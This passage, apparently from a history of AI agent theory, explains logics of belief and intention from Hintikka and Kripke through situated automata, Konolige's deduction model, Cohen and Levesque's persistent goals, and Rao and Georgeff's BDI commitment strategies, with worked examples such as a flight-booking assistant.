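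Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not settle whether Block's machine has beliefs. A transcript of its conversation could match a person's word for word, and would then compress equally well. Anyone who thinks that only the person has beliefs must point to a difference in what happens inside them.

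## 1984–1990: Two accounts of what a machine believes

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers gave two precise accounts of what a particular machine believes. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling based theirs on how the machine's states correspond to states of the world, and did not require it to store any sentences. Kurt Konolige based his on the sentences in the machine's memory and the rules it uses to draw conclusions from them. Both accounts avoid a difficulty in the logic of belief, which philosophers had developed with people in mind.

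### Belief as truth in every possible world

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this logic in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Wooldridge and Jennings explain it with a poker player who has the ace of spades and wants to work out what her opponents hold. She could describe every possible deal of the pack on a separate sheet of paper, then throw away each sheet that conflicts with what she knows, such as any that gives somebody else the ace of spades. Each remaining sheet describes a possible world, and she believes whatever is true in all of these worlds.

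The procedure is short in a game with only three cards, an ace, a king and a queen. Two players get one card each and the third card stays face down, so there are six possible deals. A player who sees that she has the ace can eliminate four of them. Her opponent has the king in one of the remaining deals and the queen in the other. She therefore believes that he has the king or the queen, but she does not believe that he has the king.

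Logicians usually formalise this idea using techniques the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1963. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true in each, and an accessibility relation. This relation links each world to the worlds the agent would consider possible if that world were actual. In the card game, it links each deal to the deals in which the player has the same card. The formula □p, which can be read as "the agent believes p" or "the agent knows p", is true in a world if p is true in every world accessible from it.

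This notation avoids both faults in the formula about Janine and Zeus. The box applies to a complete statement, so Father(Zeus, Cronos) can appear inside it. If a name can refer to different gods in different worlds, Janine can consider possible a world where Jupiter is not Zeus, so "Jupiter" cannot simply replace "Zeus" in a statement of what she believes.

Different axioms describe different kinds of believer:

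| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Accessibility relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q | any |
| D | □p → ¬□¬p | The agent never believes both p and not-p | every world has access to at least one world |
| T | □p → p | What the agent knows is true | every world has access to itself |
| 4 | □p → □□p | An agent that believes p believes that it believes p | a world two steps away is also one step away |
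| 5 | ¬□p → □¬□p | An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not | any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

Researchers often combine K, D, 4 and 5 into a logic of idealised belief. Adding T gives S5, a logic of idealised knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether 4 and 5 suit real agents. Axiom 5 is more demanding than 4 because it requires an agent to be aware of everything it doesn't know.

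### How the logic makes agents omniscient

Under a further rule, necessitation, if p is true in every world of every model, then so is □p. The agent therefore believes all of the infinitely many logical truths. Even more strangely, the rule and axiom K together imply that if an agent believes p and q, and r follows logically from them, the agent also believes r.

1. Since r follows from p and q, the formula p → (q → r) is a logical truth.
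2. By necessitation, the agent believes it: □(p → (q → r)).
3. The agent believes p, so axiom K gives □(q → r).
4. The agent also believes q, so axiom K gives □r.

The argument works for any number of premises, so an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of a logician who knows Peano's axioms for arithmetic. They assume that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from these axioms, so she must know the theorem too, although mathematicians took centuries to prove it. By the same reasoning, a program that knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

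No computer has unlimited time and memory, so many researchers concluded that possible worlds were unsuitable for describing real agents. The logic also does not explain what makes a world "possible" for a machine such as a thermostat, which does not eliminate possibilities the way the card player eliminates deals by thinking about them.

### Knowledge as a correlation with the world

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, proposed to define a machine's knowledge by the relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. He argued that the usual view was too narrow, because it held that a machine knew a fact only if it stored a sentence expressing the fact or could derive one from other stored sentences. He called his approach situated automata, an automaton being a machine that moves from one definite state to another according to its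 inputs.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, write K(x, p) for "x carries the information that p", where x is some part of the machine, such as a register or a single wire. K(x, p) holds in a world state s if p is true in every world state where x has the same value as in s. So the possible worlds are the states that the machine and its surroundings could really be in. Researchers working on networks of computers gave the worlds a similarly concrete meaning.

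Consider a weather station with one sensor bit that is on whenever it is raining and off whenever it is not, in a world with only four states:

| State | Weather | Ground | Sensor bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heavy rain | wet | on |
| 2 | light rain | wet | on |
| 3 | no rain | wet | off |
| 4 | no rain | dry | off |

The bit is on in states 1 and 2. It is raining in both, so in either state the bit carries the information that it is raining. It also carries the information that the ground is wet, though nothing measures the ground. It does not carry the information that the rain is heavy, because the rain is light in state 2. The ground is dry in state 4, but the bit does not carry that information there, because it is also off in state 3, where the ground is wet.

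According to *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986), this kind of knowledge satisfies all the axioms of S5 without any stored formulas. In the example, two states are accessible from each other when the bit has the same value in both. Every state is therefore accessible from itself, which gives axiom T. States 3 and 4 illustrate axiom 5. In both, the bit does not carry the information that the ground is wet, so it carries the information that it lacks this information. This apparent self-knowledge is only a fact about which states have the same bit value.

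The definition also depends on which states one counts as possible. Suppose we add a fifth state, in which the sensor has jammed in the on position and there is no rain. The bit then never carries the information that it is raining, even in states where the sensor works perfectly. Axiom T also means that a component can never carry false information. McCarthy wanted to explain why a computer refused to run a job by finding its mistaken belief, but K(x, p) defines knowledge, so it cannot describe such a mistake.

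Logical omniscience is much less troubling on this reading. If a register records that a hall has 91 chairs, it also carries the information that they will fit into seven equal rows, even if the machine has never done the division. As Rosenschein points out in a paper included in Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, infinitely many formulas may follow from the information in one finite value, but this does no harm because the machine needn't represent them separately. The British researcher Nigel Seel took up the same point in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems* (1991), arguing that omniscience looks like a problem when one assumes that agents work by manipulating formulas, but looks different for a machine that simply reacts to its inputs.

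A machine that turns on a light whenever the chairs fit into seven rows must still do the division. Rosenschein describes this as translating information from the form used in one part of the machine into the form used in another. Some translations take little circuitry, while others need an enormous circuit. The logic thus leaves the work of reasoning out of its definition of knowledge, and the engineer has to provide for it in the design. Dennett's sheik has the same difficulty with his encyclopaedia.

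### Compiling the sentences away

Rosenschein and Kaelbling wanted to program robots. Sentences are convenient for a programmer, but a robot that derives facts from a database of sentences may respond too slowly to a changing world. Rosenschein and Kaelbling therefore wrote compilers that do the reasoning in advance and produce a digital circuit that responds in a fixed time.

The programmer must tell RULER, the program for perception, what the input signals mean, which facts always hold, and how the world changes. Wooldridge and Jennings quote an example of Kaelbling's in which the programmer states that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet.

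RULER works backwards from the requested output, much as a logic-programming system does. It searches for proofs that the ground is wet now, and for proofs that it will be wet at the next tick given what holds at this one. From each proof it keeps only the operations on signals. If there is also an input for sunshine, the resulting circuit could turn the output on if the rain bit is on, or if the output was on at the previous tick and the sun has not come out. This takes only a few logic gates and one bit of memory, none of which contains the word "rain" or the rule that rain makes the ground wet.

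The ground is certainly wet when this output is on, but it may be wet or dry when the output is off, because someone may have used a hose. Rosenschein proved by induction that if the inputs have their stated meaning and the description of the world is correct, each internal state has its intended meaning at every tick.

The same method can handle numbers. In one of Rosenschein's examples, the pair of values (1, 14) means that Fred's age is at least 14. If the first value is 0, the pair carries no information about his age. Given two lower bounds, the circuit keeps the larger. If the programmer adds the fact that 18-year-olds can vote, the compiler turns it into a comparison with 18.

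RULER can search for more proofs the longer it runs. A programmer who stops it early still gets a correct circuit, but its states may carry less information. Rosenschein tried it only on small examples of tracking and combining objects. He also noted that a constant-time circuit might need an impractical number of gates.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein used GAPPS to specify the robot's actions. The programmer gives it an overall goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones (for example, to get a block into a room, push it there). GAPPS turns these into pairs of conditions and actions, and then into a circuit that outputs the action paired with the first true condition.

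Suppose a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into room 3 and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. It normally pushes the block without speaking. If the block is in a corner, the robot cannot get behind it without hitting the wall. Not bothering people has the lowest priority, so the circuit's next applicable action is to ask somebody to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. All the reasoning about goals happened during compilation, and the running circuit only checks which condition is true, although an observer would naturally describe the robot as realising that it needed help.

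### What Seel showed about simple automata

An observer and an engineer can give very different descriptions of the same machine. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey, *Agent theories and architectures*, Seel (1989) developed a mathematical model of machines that interact with their surroundings in step with one another. One example was an agent in a Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists train animals by rewarding certain responses. Seel described the agent first as a mechanism, which he also simulated on a computer, then by its inputs and outputs over time, and then by its beliefs and desires.

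In a later and plainer account, *The Intentional Description of Reactive Systems*, Seel illustrates the puzzle with a robot that falls into a hole. An onlooker who says the robot didn't know the hole was there can be right without understanding the engineering. For Seel, the onlooker's sentence is a formula in a logic of knowledge and goals, while the engineer's description is an automaton. The automaton is a model of the logic, so one can check whether the formula is true of it.

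Wooldridge and Jennings take Seel's thesis to show that even very simple automata can be consistently described as having beliefs and desires. Rosenschein and Kaelbling had reached a similar conclusion by analysing single logic gates as agents with knowledge. Consistency is therefore a very weak test of whether something is an agent. That helps to explain why Wooldridge and Jennings ask for the *simplest* consistent description, a requirement on which their definition mostly depends.

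### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige started from the programs that most artificial intelligence researchers were writing. These typically had a database of facts and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. The procedure was often logically incomplete, meaning that it missed some conclusions that followed from the facts.

In his deduction model of 1986, an agent is a pair (Δ, ρ). Δ is a base set of sentences, and ρ is a set of inference rules. The closure of the pair contains every sentence that one can prove from Δ using only the rules in ρ, and the agent believes a sentence exactly if it is in the closure:

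[i]φ if and only if φ ∈ close(Δᵢ, ρᵢ),

where [i]φ means that agent i believes φ. The subscripts allow different agents to have different facts and different powers of reasoning.

Suppose that a scheduling program stores three sentences about a meeting room:

- If the projector works, its light is on.
- The light is not on.
- If the projector does not work, choose another room.

The program's only rule is modus ponens, which derives q from p and "if p then q". It cannot apply this rule to the first sentence, because it has no sentence stating that the projector works, or to the third, because it has none stating that the projector does not work. The closure therefore contains only the three original sentences, and the program books the room.

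It follows logically that the projector does not work, since otherwise the light would be on. In possible-worlds semantics the program would have to believe this, so that account cannot explain the bad booking. In Konolige's model the program does not believe it, because it lacks the rule that turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". With that rule added, it can derive "if the light is not on, the projector does not work", then that the projector does not work, and finally that it should choose another room, so the missing rule explains the bad booking.

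The model also distinguishes beliefs about Zeus from beliefs about Jupiter, because they are different sentences. An agent can infer one from the other only if it has a sentence stating that Zeus and Jupiter are the same god and a rule that allows the substitution. This sensitivity to wording can be a drawback, because an agent without a suitable rule might believe "p and q" but not "q and p", which people would ordinarily consider the same belief.

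Konolige's agent need not be fully omniscient, but he assumed for simplicity that it applies its rules wherever it can, so it immediately believes everything they could ever yield. If the rules are logically complete, the agent is still omniscient. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* deals with this by following the reasoning step by step. Its agent has a finite set of beliefs at each moment, and the set changes as the agent reasons.

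Hector Levesque had tried a compromise in 1984, distinguishing an agent's explicit beliefs, a relatively small set, from its implicit beliefs, which include all the consequences of the explicit ones. Implicit belief has the usual possible-worlds semantics. Explicit belief has a weaker semantics based on "situations", which, unlike worlds, need not settle every question. In the projector example, the scheduler would believe only implicitly that the projector does not work. Critics found situations even more mysterious than worlds, and the logic still credited agents with unrealistic reasoning in some cases. In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Duc objected more broadly that weakening the logic avoids omniscience but gives up much of what we expect of rational agents.

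### Are these beliefs real states?

The two accounts differ on the circuit for wet ground. A second weather station could store the programmer's rules as sentences and reason with them each time it receives a signal. Given enough time, it would produce the same output as the circuit. Konolige's model applies directly to the second station, but the circuit has no beliefs under that model because it has no sentences. Under Rosenschein's definition, the output of each station carries the information that the ground is wet.

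Neither side is necessarily mistaken. Under Rosenschein's definition, what a machine knows is a matter of fact once the machine and its possible surroundings are fixed. Whether the bit is on in any state without rain doesn't depend on what anyone finds convenient, so the definition improves on an ascription that is merely useful. But this knowledge is still not a stored attitude, because the programmer's sentences were in the specification and the compiler removed them.

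The definition is also far too broad to distinguish things that have beliefs from things that don't. It applies to a wire as well as to a robot, and mathematically it could also apply to a puddle, whose depth carries information about recent rain. To attribute beliefs to the robot but not the puddle, we need a further condition, such as Bennett's requirement that beliefs and desires unify varied behaviour.

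Konolige's account supplies the kind of internal difference that was missing in Block's argument about the machine with the giant table of conversations. A program that derives its answers from premises works differently from one that looks them up, even if they type the same words. But the model doesn't explain why a stored sentence is about the projector. If a programmer replaced every word in the database with a meaningless code, the program could still make the same derivations. The code is presumably connected to a projector by the way it changes when somebody switches the projector on or off, which is the sort of connection Rosenschein studied. Each account is therefore more useful for answering questions about the other than for refuting it. Neither settles whether a belief must be a sentence, since Konolige built that into his model and Rosenschein left it out of his.

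### Why desires and intentions were harder

Correlation can explain what a machine's knowledge is about, but this explanation does not carry over to desires. The rain sensor's state is about rain because it correlates with rain. But a robot that wants the block to be in room 3 has this desire mainly while the block is somewhere else, and the block may never get there. So the desire may not correlate with what the robot wants.

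Kaelbling and Rosenschein defined goals indirectly. They assumed one fixed overall goal, N for "Nirvana", and wrote

G(x, p) ≡ K(x, p → N),

so that x has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies Nirvana. It follows that an agent with the goal q, and the information that p implies q, also has the goal p, which is how one finds subgoals. But an impossible condition implies everything, so it is always a goal, as they note. Adding an irrelevant condition to a goal gives another goal as well. If getting the block into room 3 implies Nirvana, then so does getting it there while the building burns down.

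The more usual approach represents goals by possible worlds in which the agent gets what it wants, and it has the opposite problem of counting side effects as goals. Suppose someone has the goal of going to the dentist and believes that this will hurt. If she suffers pain in every world in which she goes, the logic implies that she has the goal of suffering pain. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition avoids this because pain does not imply healthy teeth, but it counts too many means as goals instead. Omniscience was tolerable for information because a signal can carry more than anybody uses, but it is much harder to accept that a person wants everything her wishes entail.

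Their definition also takes the machine's ultimate goal, N, for granted. The correlation between the machine's states and the world determines what information the machine has, but it doesn't determine N, which in practice the programmer chooses. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say that a fixed goal like this is "nothing more than a specification", and that attributing it to the agent is somewhat superfluous.

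Intentions add another difficulty, because an intention makes an action more likely without guaranteeing it. A register's value at one moment also does not show whether the agent will keep to its plan at the next. Wooldridge and Jennings, reviewing the attempts in 1995, thought it unclear how to ground either desires or intentions as Rosenschein and Kaelbling had grounded knowledge. Researchers who developed logics of intention from 1987 onward started with what it means to stick to a plan.

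## 1987–1995: Intention as commitment to a course of action

### Why an intention is more than a desire

These researchers drew on the American philosopher Michael Bratman, whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987. Bratman argued that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Suppose a researcher wants to attend a conference in Sydney and also wants to stay at home that week to finish a book. She may have both desires for months, and each is only one influence on what she does. Once she intends to go to Sydney, she has settled the question and can stop weighing one desire against the other.

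Her intention also changes what she thinks about next, and it commits her in ways that a mere desire to go would not. She has to work out how to get to Sydney. If somebody invites her to speak in London that week, she can decline without comparing the two events, because she can't be in both places. She also keeps track of her progress, so if the first flight she tries is full, she looks for another.

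On Bratman's account, people need intentions because they have little time to think. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out the best action afresh at every moment, but a person who tried this would never finish deliberating. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), the computer scientist Munindar Singh gives the example of someone committed to being at the airport at six. If no taxi stops, she tries again, walks to a better corner, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift. Because she is committed, she doesn't have to keep planning all day where to be at six. But hijacking a bus to get there would take the commitment too far.

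In 1984 James Allen identified the intention to do something later with the belief that one will carry out a plan that includes it. Singh's chapter *Intentions*, in his 1994 book on multiagent systems, explains that this fails because people can believe they will do something without being committed to it. A heavy sleeper who expects to sleep through her alarm doesn't intend to, and may put a second clock across the room. People can also intend something without believing they will succeed, although it would be irrational to intend it while believing that it will not happen. Singh concedes that a better definition might pick out a special class of beliefs about one's own future actions, but he sees little to gain from it, since one might as well call those beliefs intentions. Treating intention separately is therefore partly a matter of convenience.

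### Cohen and Levesque's seven properties

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed the best-known logic based on Bratman's work and presented it in the 1990 journal article *Intention is choice with commitment*. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, they first needed it as groundwork for a theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as making requests. The abstract of their companion chapter, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), describes its principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

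They wanted the theory to give intentions seven properties, of which the first three are Bratman's:

1. An intention poses a problem for the agent, which must find a way to achieve it.
2. It rules out other intentions that conflict with it.
3. The agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and is inclined to try again if they fail.
4. The agent believes that what it intends is possible.
5. The agent does not believe that it will fail to bring it about.
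6. Under certain circumstances, the agent believes that it will bring it about.
7. The agent need not intend all the side effects it expects.

Property 5 allows the researcher to be unsure whether she will reach Sydney, but not to be sure that she won't. The list is still used in teaching, for instance in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017).

### Goals that persist

In this logic, each possible world is a single line of events running from the past into the future. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and has as a goal whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen. Cohen and Levesque require the chosen worlds to be among those the agent considers possible. They call this requirement realism, because it prevents an agent from choosing a future it believes cannot happen.

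Realism also implies that everything an agent believes is one of its goals. If the researcher believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, the sun rises in every world she considers possible, and therefore in every world she has chosen. A "goal" here is any feature that all the chosen worlds share, whether or not she cares about it.

Cohen and Levesque express commitment by defining a persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, except that GOAL replaces their CHOOSE, the definition is

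(P-GOAL x p) ≡ G ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬G],

where G is short for (GOAL x (LATER p)). LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some later time, and □¬p means that p is false now and always will be. An agent x therefore has p as a persistent goal if it meets three conditions:

- In all the worlds x has chosen, p comes true later.
- x believes that p is not true yet.
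- Before x gives up the goal, x must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The last condition describes when the agent *may* give up the goal, and realism implies that it *must* do so at that point. If the agent believes that p is already true, then p is true now in all its chosen worlds, so in none of them is p false now and true later. If the agent believes that p will never be true, then p never comes true in any of its chosen worlds. Either belief is therefore incompatible with keeping the goal.

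### A flight booking from start to finish

Suppose the researcher asks a digital assistant to book her a seat to Sydney, and p is the statement that it has booked one.

| Day | What happens | What the assistant believes about p | The persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The researcher asks for a seat | Not true yet, but possible | The assistant adopts it |
| Tuesday | The cheapest flight sells out before the assistant can pay | Not true yet, but possible | It must keep the goal, so it tries another airline |
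| Wednesday | The organisers cancel the conference | Not true yet, but possible | It must keep the goal |
| Thursday | An airline confirms a seat | True | It must drop the goal |

On Tuesday the assistant behaves as property 3 requires, but on Wednesday it persists and books a useless flight, just as a plain procedure would. Cohen and Levesque deal with such cases by allowing an agent to adopt a goal relative to a reason. If the reason is that the researcher is going to the conference, the assistant may drop the goal on Wednesday, when it stops believing that she is going.

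Not every persistent goal is an intention. An agent can have the persistent goal that it should rain, but intending is about what one does oneself. Cohen and Levesque therefore define an intention to perform an action a as a particular kind of persistent goal:

(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a)).

The question mark indicates a test and the semicolon means "followed by". The agent has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The belief is required to rule out accidents. Someone who intends to ring a doorbell but trips and falls against it has rung the bell without carrying out the intention.

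A second definition covers intending a state of affairs, such as having a seat. The agent is committed to bringing the state about by some series of actions, and believed beforehand that such a series would work. It doesn't need to know which series when it forms the intention, so the assistant can intend to book a seat before it has found an airline.

Several of the desired properties follow from these definitions. Property 5 follows from realism, because the agent succeeds in at least one world it considers possible. Property 2 holds at least when the agent recognizes the conflict, since an agent that always believes doing a would prevent it from doing b can't intend to do a and then b.

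### The dentist's pain

Property 7, that agents need not intend all the expected side effects of their intentions, is harder to satisfy because of realism, which requires an agent's chosen worlds to be among those it believes possible. If a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt, she feels pain in all her chosen worlds, so the pain counts as one of her goals.

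Cohen and Levesque accept this, but deny that pain is a *persistent* goal. On her way to the dentist, the patient may hear about a new anaesthetic and stop believing that the filling will hurt. Some of her chosen worlds will then contain a painless filling, so pain will no longer be a goal. She will have dropped the goal without believing either that she has already suffered the pain or that she never will. She was therefore never committed to the pain and did not intend it.

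Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, point out that this solution works only if the patient can change her mind. If she will always believe that fillings hurt, her goal of having pain lasts as long as her goal of having the filling, and the logic implies that she intends both. But an agent can be certain of a side effect without intending it. In an example of Bratman's that Singh repeats, a bomber intends to destroy a munitions factory and believes that the explosion will also destroy the school next door, but he does not intend to destroy the school.

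Bratman explains the difference by what intentions do. The bomber doesn't look for ways to destroy the school, and he wouldn't reject a plan because it spared the school. If the school survived, he wouldn't go back to destroy it. Cohen and Levesque try to capture this in their definition through the conditions for dropping a goal, which are too indirect a test.

### Singh's objections

In 1991 Singh argued that the conditions for dropping an intention were too strict. Suppose Joe intends to go to Mars, but gives up when he realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He has not reached Mars and does not believe it impossible, so he doesn't meet those conditions. Making his intention relative to a reason doesn't help, because he wanted to go down in history as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, and he still does.

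Singh then asked what could justify the conditions. An agent gains nothing by pursuing a goal that it has already achieved or that is impossible, so both conditions seem to be special cases of the maxim that one should keep an intention as long as it is useful. Singh considered this maxim a tautology. An agent that followed it would also have to check at every moment whether its intention was still worthwhile, so having the intention would save it no effort.

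This objection is stronger against Cohen and Levesque's justification than against their definition. An agent that follows their rules has to check for only two beliefs, and need not calculate whether the goal is still worth pursuing. But Singh is right that they give no reason to stop at these two conditions. He proposes that the agent set a level of commitment when it deliberates, based on the benefit it expects. The agent reconsiders only when it has spent much more effort than this level, or has tried every method it knows that is easy and safe enough. An assistant that commits an hour of searching to the flight would not reconsider after ten minutes.

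Singh raised three more objections in 1992, which Creel and colleagues report and try to answer. One concerns a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's, which goes as follows:

1. By assumption, an agent does not keep any goal forever, so at some point it drops its persistent goal p.
2. By definition, it must first believe that p is true or that p will never be true.
3. Suppose it never comes to believe that p is impossible. Then it must at some point believe that p is true.
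4. Suppose also that it is competent about p, meaning that it believes p only when p is true. Then p comes true.

This argument doesn't require the agent to do anything. A farmer who has the persistent goal that it should rain, never loses hope and can recognise rain will get rain. The theorem still holds if it never rains, because the farmer must then either lose hope or keep her goal forever, which makes one of the premises false. But the theorem does not connect success with action, as a theory of intention should. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent does not put off acting forever. Unless it comes to believe its goal is impossible, it eventually forms a definite plan and believes it is carrying out that plan. This rules out absurd cases like the farmer's, but it simply assumes the link between commitment and action.

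Another objection is that the theory implies an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To have the persistent goal of having just done something, the agent must believe that it has not just done it. Someone who has just rung an alarm therefore cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of their outcomes, which differ each time. The second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot at that time, and a lumberjack's second blow makes a deeper cut.

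Singh's remaining objection concerns agents with several intentions. The definition requires the agent to believe, just before it starts, that the exact sequence of actions is about to happen. If the assistant is booking a flight and arranging a dinner, it would have to know in advance how the steps of the two tasks will alternate. Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing a weak intention, which requires no complete plan, from a strong one, which the agent has when it believes it is carrying out a plan that will work. This is closer to Bratman's view that people usually make partial plans and fill in the details as they go.

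### Three attitudes over branching time

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne agreed with Bratman that intention cannot be reduced to other attitudes. Their logic treats belief, goal and intention as three separate primitives, each with its own accessibility relation. They treat goals as desires that the agent has chosen and that must be consistent with one another. Logics and programs that use these three attitudes are known as BDI, for belief, desire and intention.

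Their possible worlds also have a different shape, that of a tree with a single past and many possible futures. The branches of a tree are the agent's options, and different trees represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) gives the example of a program that guides an aircraft to an airport without knowing the exact wind speed. The program has one tree for each wind speed it considers possible, with branches for the various speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft could fly. Removing every branch on which the aircraft does not land at the required time gives the worlds the program desires. Keeping only the best of the remaining branches, for instance those that use the least fuel, gives the worlds it intends.

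A statement is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch from the present moment and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. Writing ◇p for "p is true at some point on this branch", the main axioms are:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| GOAL(optional ◇p) → BEL(optional ◇p) | An agent whose goals include p being an option believes that it is one |
| INTEND(optional ◇p) → GOAL(optional ◇p) | What the agent intends to be an option is also an option among its goals |
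| INTEND(does(e)) → does(e) | If the agent intends to do a basic action now, it attempts it, though it may fail |
| done(e) → BEL(done(e)) | The agent notices every basic event that has just happened |
| INTEND(p) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(p) | The agent eventually gives up every intention |

Rao and Georgeff replace realism with a weaker link between beliefs and goals. Each world the agent considers possible must contain a smaller tree that is one of its goal worlds, but there may be other goal worlds that do not come from any world it considers possible. The dental patient may therefore have a goal world in which the filling does not hurt, even though she is certain that it will. Since she does not feel pain in *all* her goal worlds, pain is not a goal. The same reasoning applies to her intentions, and it holds however long she stays certain. She can still use her belief about the pain to decide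 to take a strong painkiller.

This solves the problem that Cohen and Levesque left open, but the logic does not explain why a world with a painless filling, which the patient believes impossible, should be one of her goals. It also solves the problem only for side effects that follow from the patient's beliefs. Singh supposes that having an operation logically entails spending a day in hospital. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, anyone who intends the operation then intends the day in hospital, because intentions are closed under logical consequence. Their agents even intend every logical truth. This is the problem of omniscience again, and it is much less plausible for intentions than for beliefs.

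### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Because intention is a primitive in this logic, its definition does not determine when an agent should drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff could therefore describe different kinds of agent by adding different axioms. In the table, I(p) is short for INTEND(inevitable ◇p), the intention that p will come true whatever happens. "A U B" means that A remains true until B is true, or forever if B never is.

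| Strategy | Axiom | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | I(p) → inevitable (I(p) U BEL(p)) | it believes that it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | I(p) → inevitable (I(p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p))) | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is an option |
| Open-minded | I(p) → inevitable (I(p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p))) | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

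If every airline stops flying to Sydney, a blindly committed assistant keeps trying to book a seat. A single-minded one gives up, but it would keep trying if flights were still running and only the conference had been cancelled. An open-minded assistant can give up in both cases. It can give up when the flights stop because, by the first axiom in the earlier table, an agent cannot have a goal that it no longer believes is an option.

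Cohen and Levesque's agents fit into this scheme if one also assumes their beliefs are true. An agent that drops a goal only under the two basic conditions is single-minded, and one whose goals also depend on reasons is open-minded.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded. The last of the main axioms requires it to give up its intention at some point, and it cannot do so until it believes it has succeeded. So even if there are no flights, the assistant will eventually believe it has booked one. If all its beliefs are true, it will really have booked one, but Rao and Georgeff admit that real agents can hardly meet this condition.

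Rao and Georgeff also admit that the proof does not use the axiom connecting intention to action, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts. Singh found the same fault in Cohen and Levesque's theorem. Rao and Georgeff therefore prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and, after each action, still has the beliefs it expected to have. The agent can control whether it acts on its intentions, but it can count on keeping its beliefs only if nothing unexpected happens.

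The result also helps with a puzzle from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in which a hero intends to rescue Little Nell from an oncoming train. The hero reasons that she will be safe because he is going to rescue her, so he need not do anything. An agent that knows Rao and Georgeff's result can see that its success depends on continuing to act.

Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Singh, by contrast, concluded that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. Singh seems right about an assistant that still insists on buying the ticket when it no longer aims to get the researcher to the conference. Being stubborn about means is more sensible when the end has not changed and finding a new plan would take a long time.

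### Intentions as stored data

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA), a program design based on Bratman's philosophy. It stores beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, along with a library of plans. Two components generate new options, one by looking for ways to carry out the agent's existing intentions and the other by monitoring the environment for opportunities and threats.

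A filter then compares each option with the stored intentions. A deliberation process weighs the compatible options against one another and adds the ones it chooses to the intentions. The program normally discards incompatible options without weighing them, which saves time, but an override mechanism lets through any that seem important enough. For example, an assistant that has planned a trip to Sydney could ignore a cheap flight to London but would still reconsider if its owner fell ill.

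Rao and Georgeff considered IRMA too abstract to use as a practical system. They gave their own engineering argument for storing beliefs, desires and intentions in programs for tasks such as managing air traffic. Such a program needs stored beliefs because it cannot observe everything at once. For example, only some aircraft may report the wind at their location. The program also needs information about its objectives, although it could calculate their priorities when needed instead of storing them. Beliefs and objectives would be enough if the world did not change while the program worked.

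But the wind may change while the program is calculating a plan or carrying one out. Decision theory would have the program choose again after every change, which may take so long that the new choice is also out of date. A conventional program would finish what it started, even if the plan no longer worked. To reconsider its plan after some changes but not all, the program must remember what it last decided. Rao and Georgeff call this stored decision the program's intentions.

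Their argument shows that such a program needs a stored plan and a rule for revising it, but not that it needs anything else people associate with intending. Rao and Georgeff also say that a designer may specify a system by its beliefs, desires and intentions without building a data structure for each. They recommend including these structures because they make the system easier to build, maintain and verify, and help it communicate with people and other programs.

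### The Procedural Reasoning System

Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already described a working program of this kind, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), in 1986. In the simplified version that Rao and Georgeff describe, the beliefs are simple facts about the present, such as the position of an aircraft, and cannot include "or" or "if" statements.

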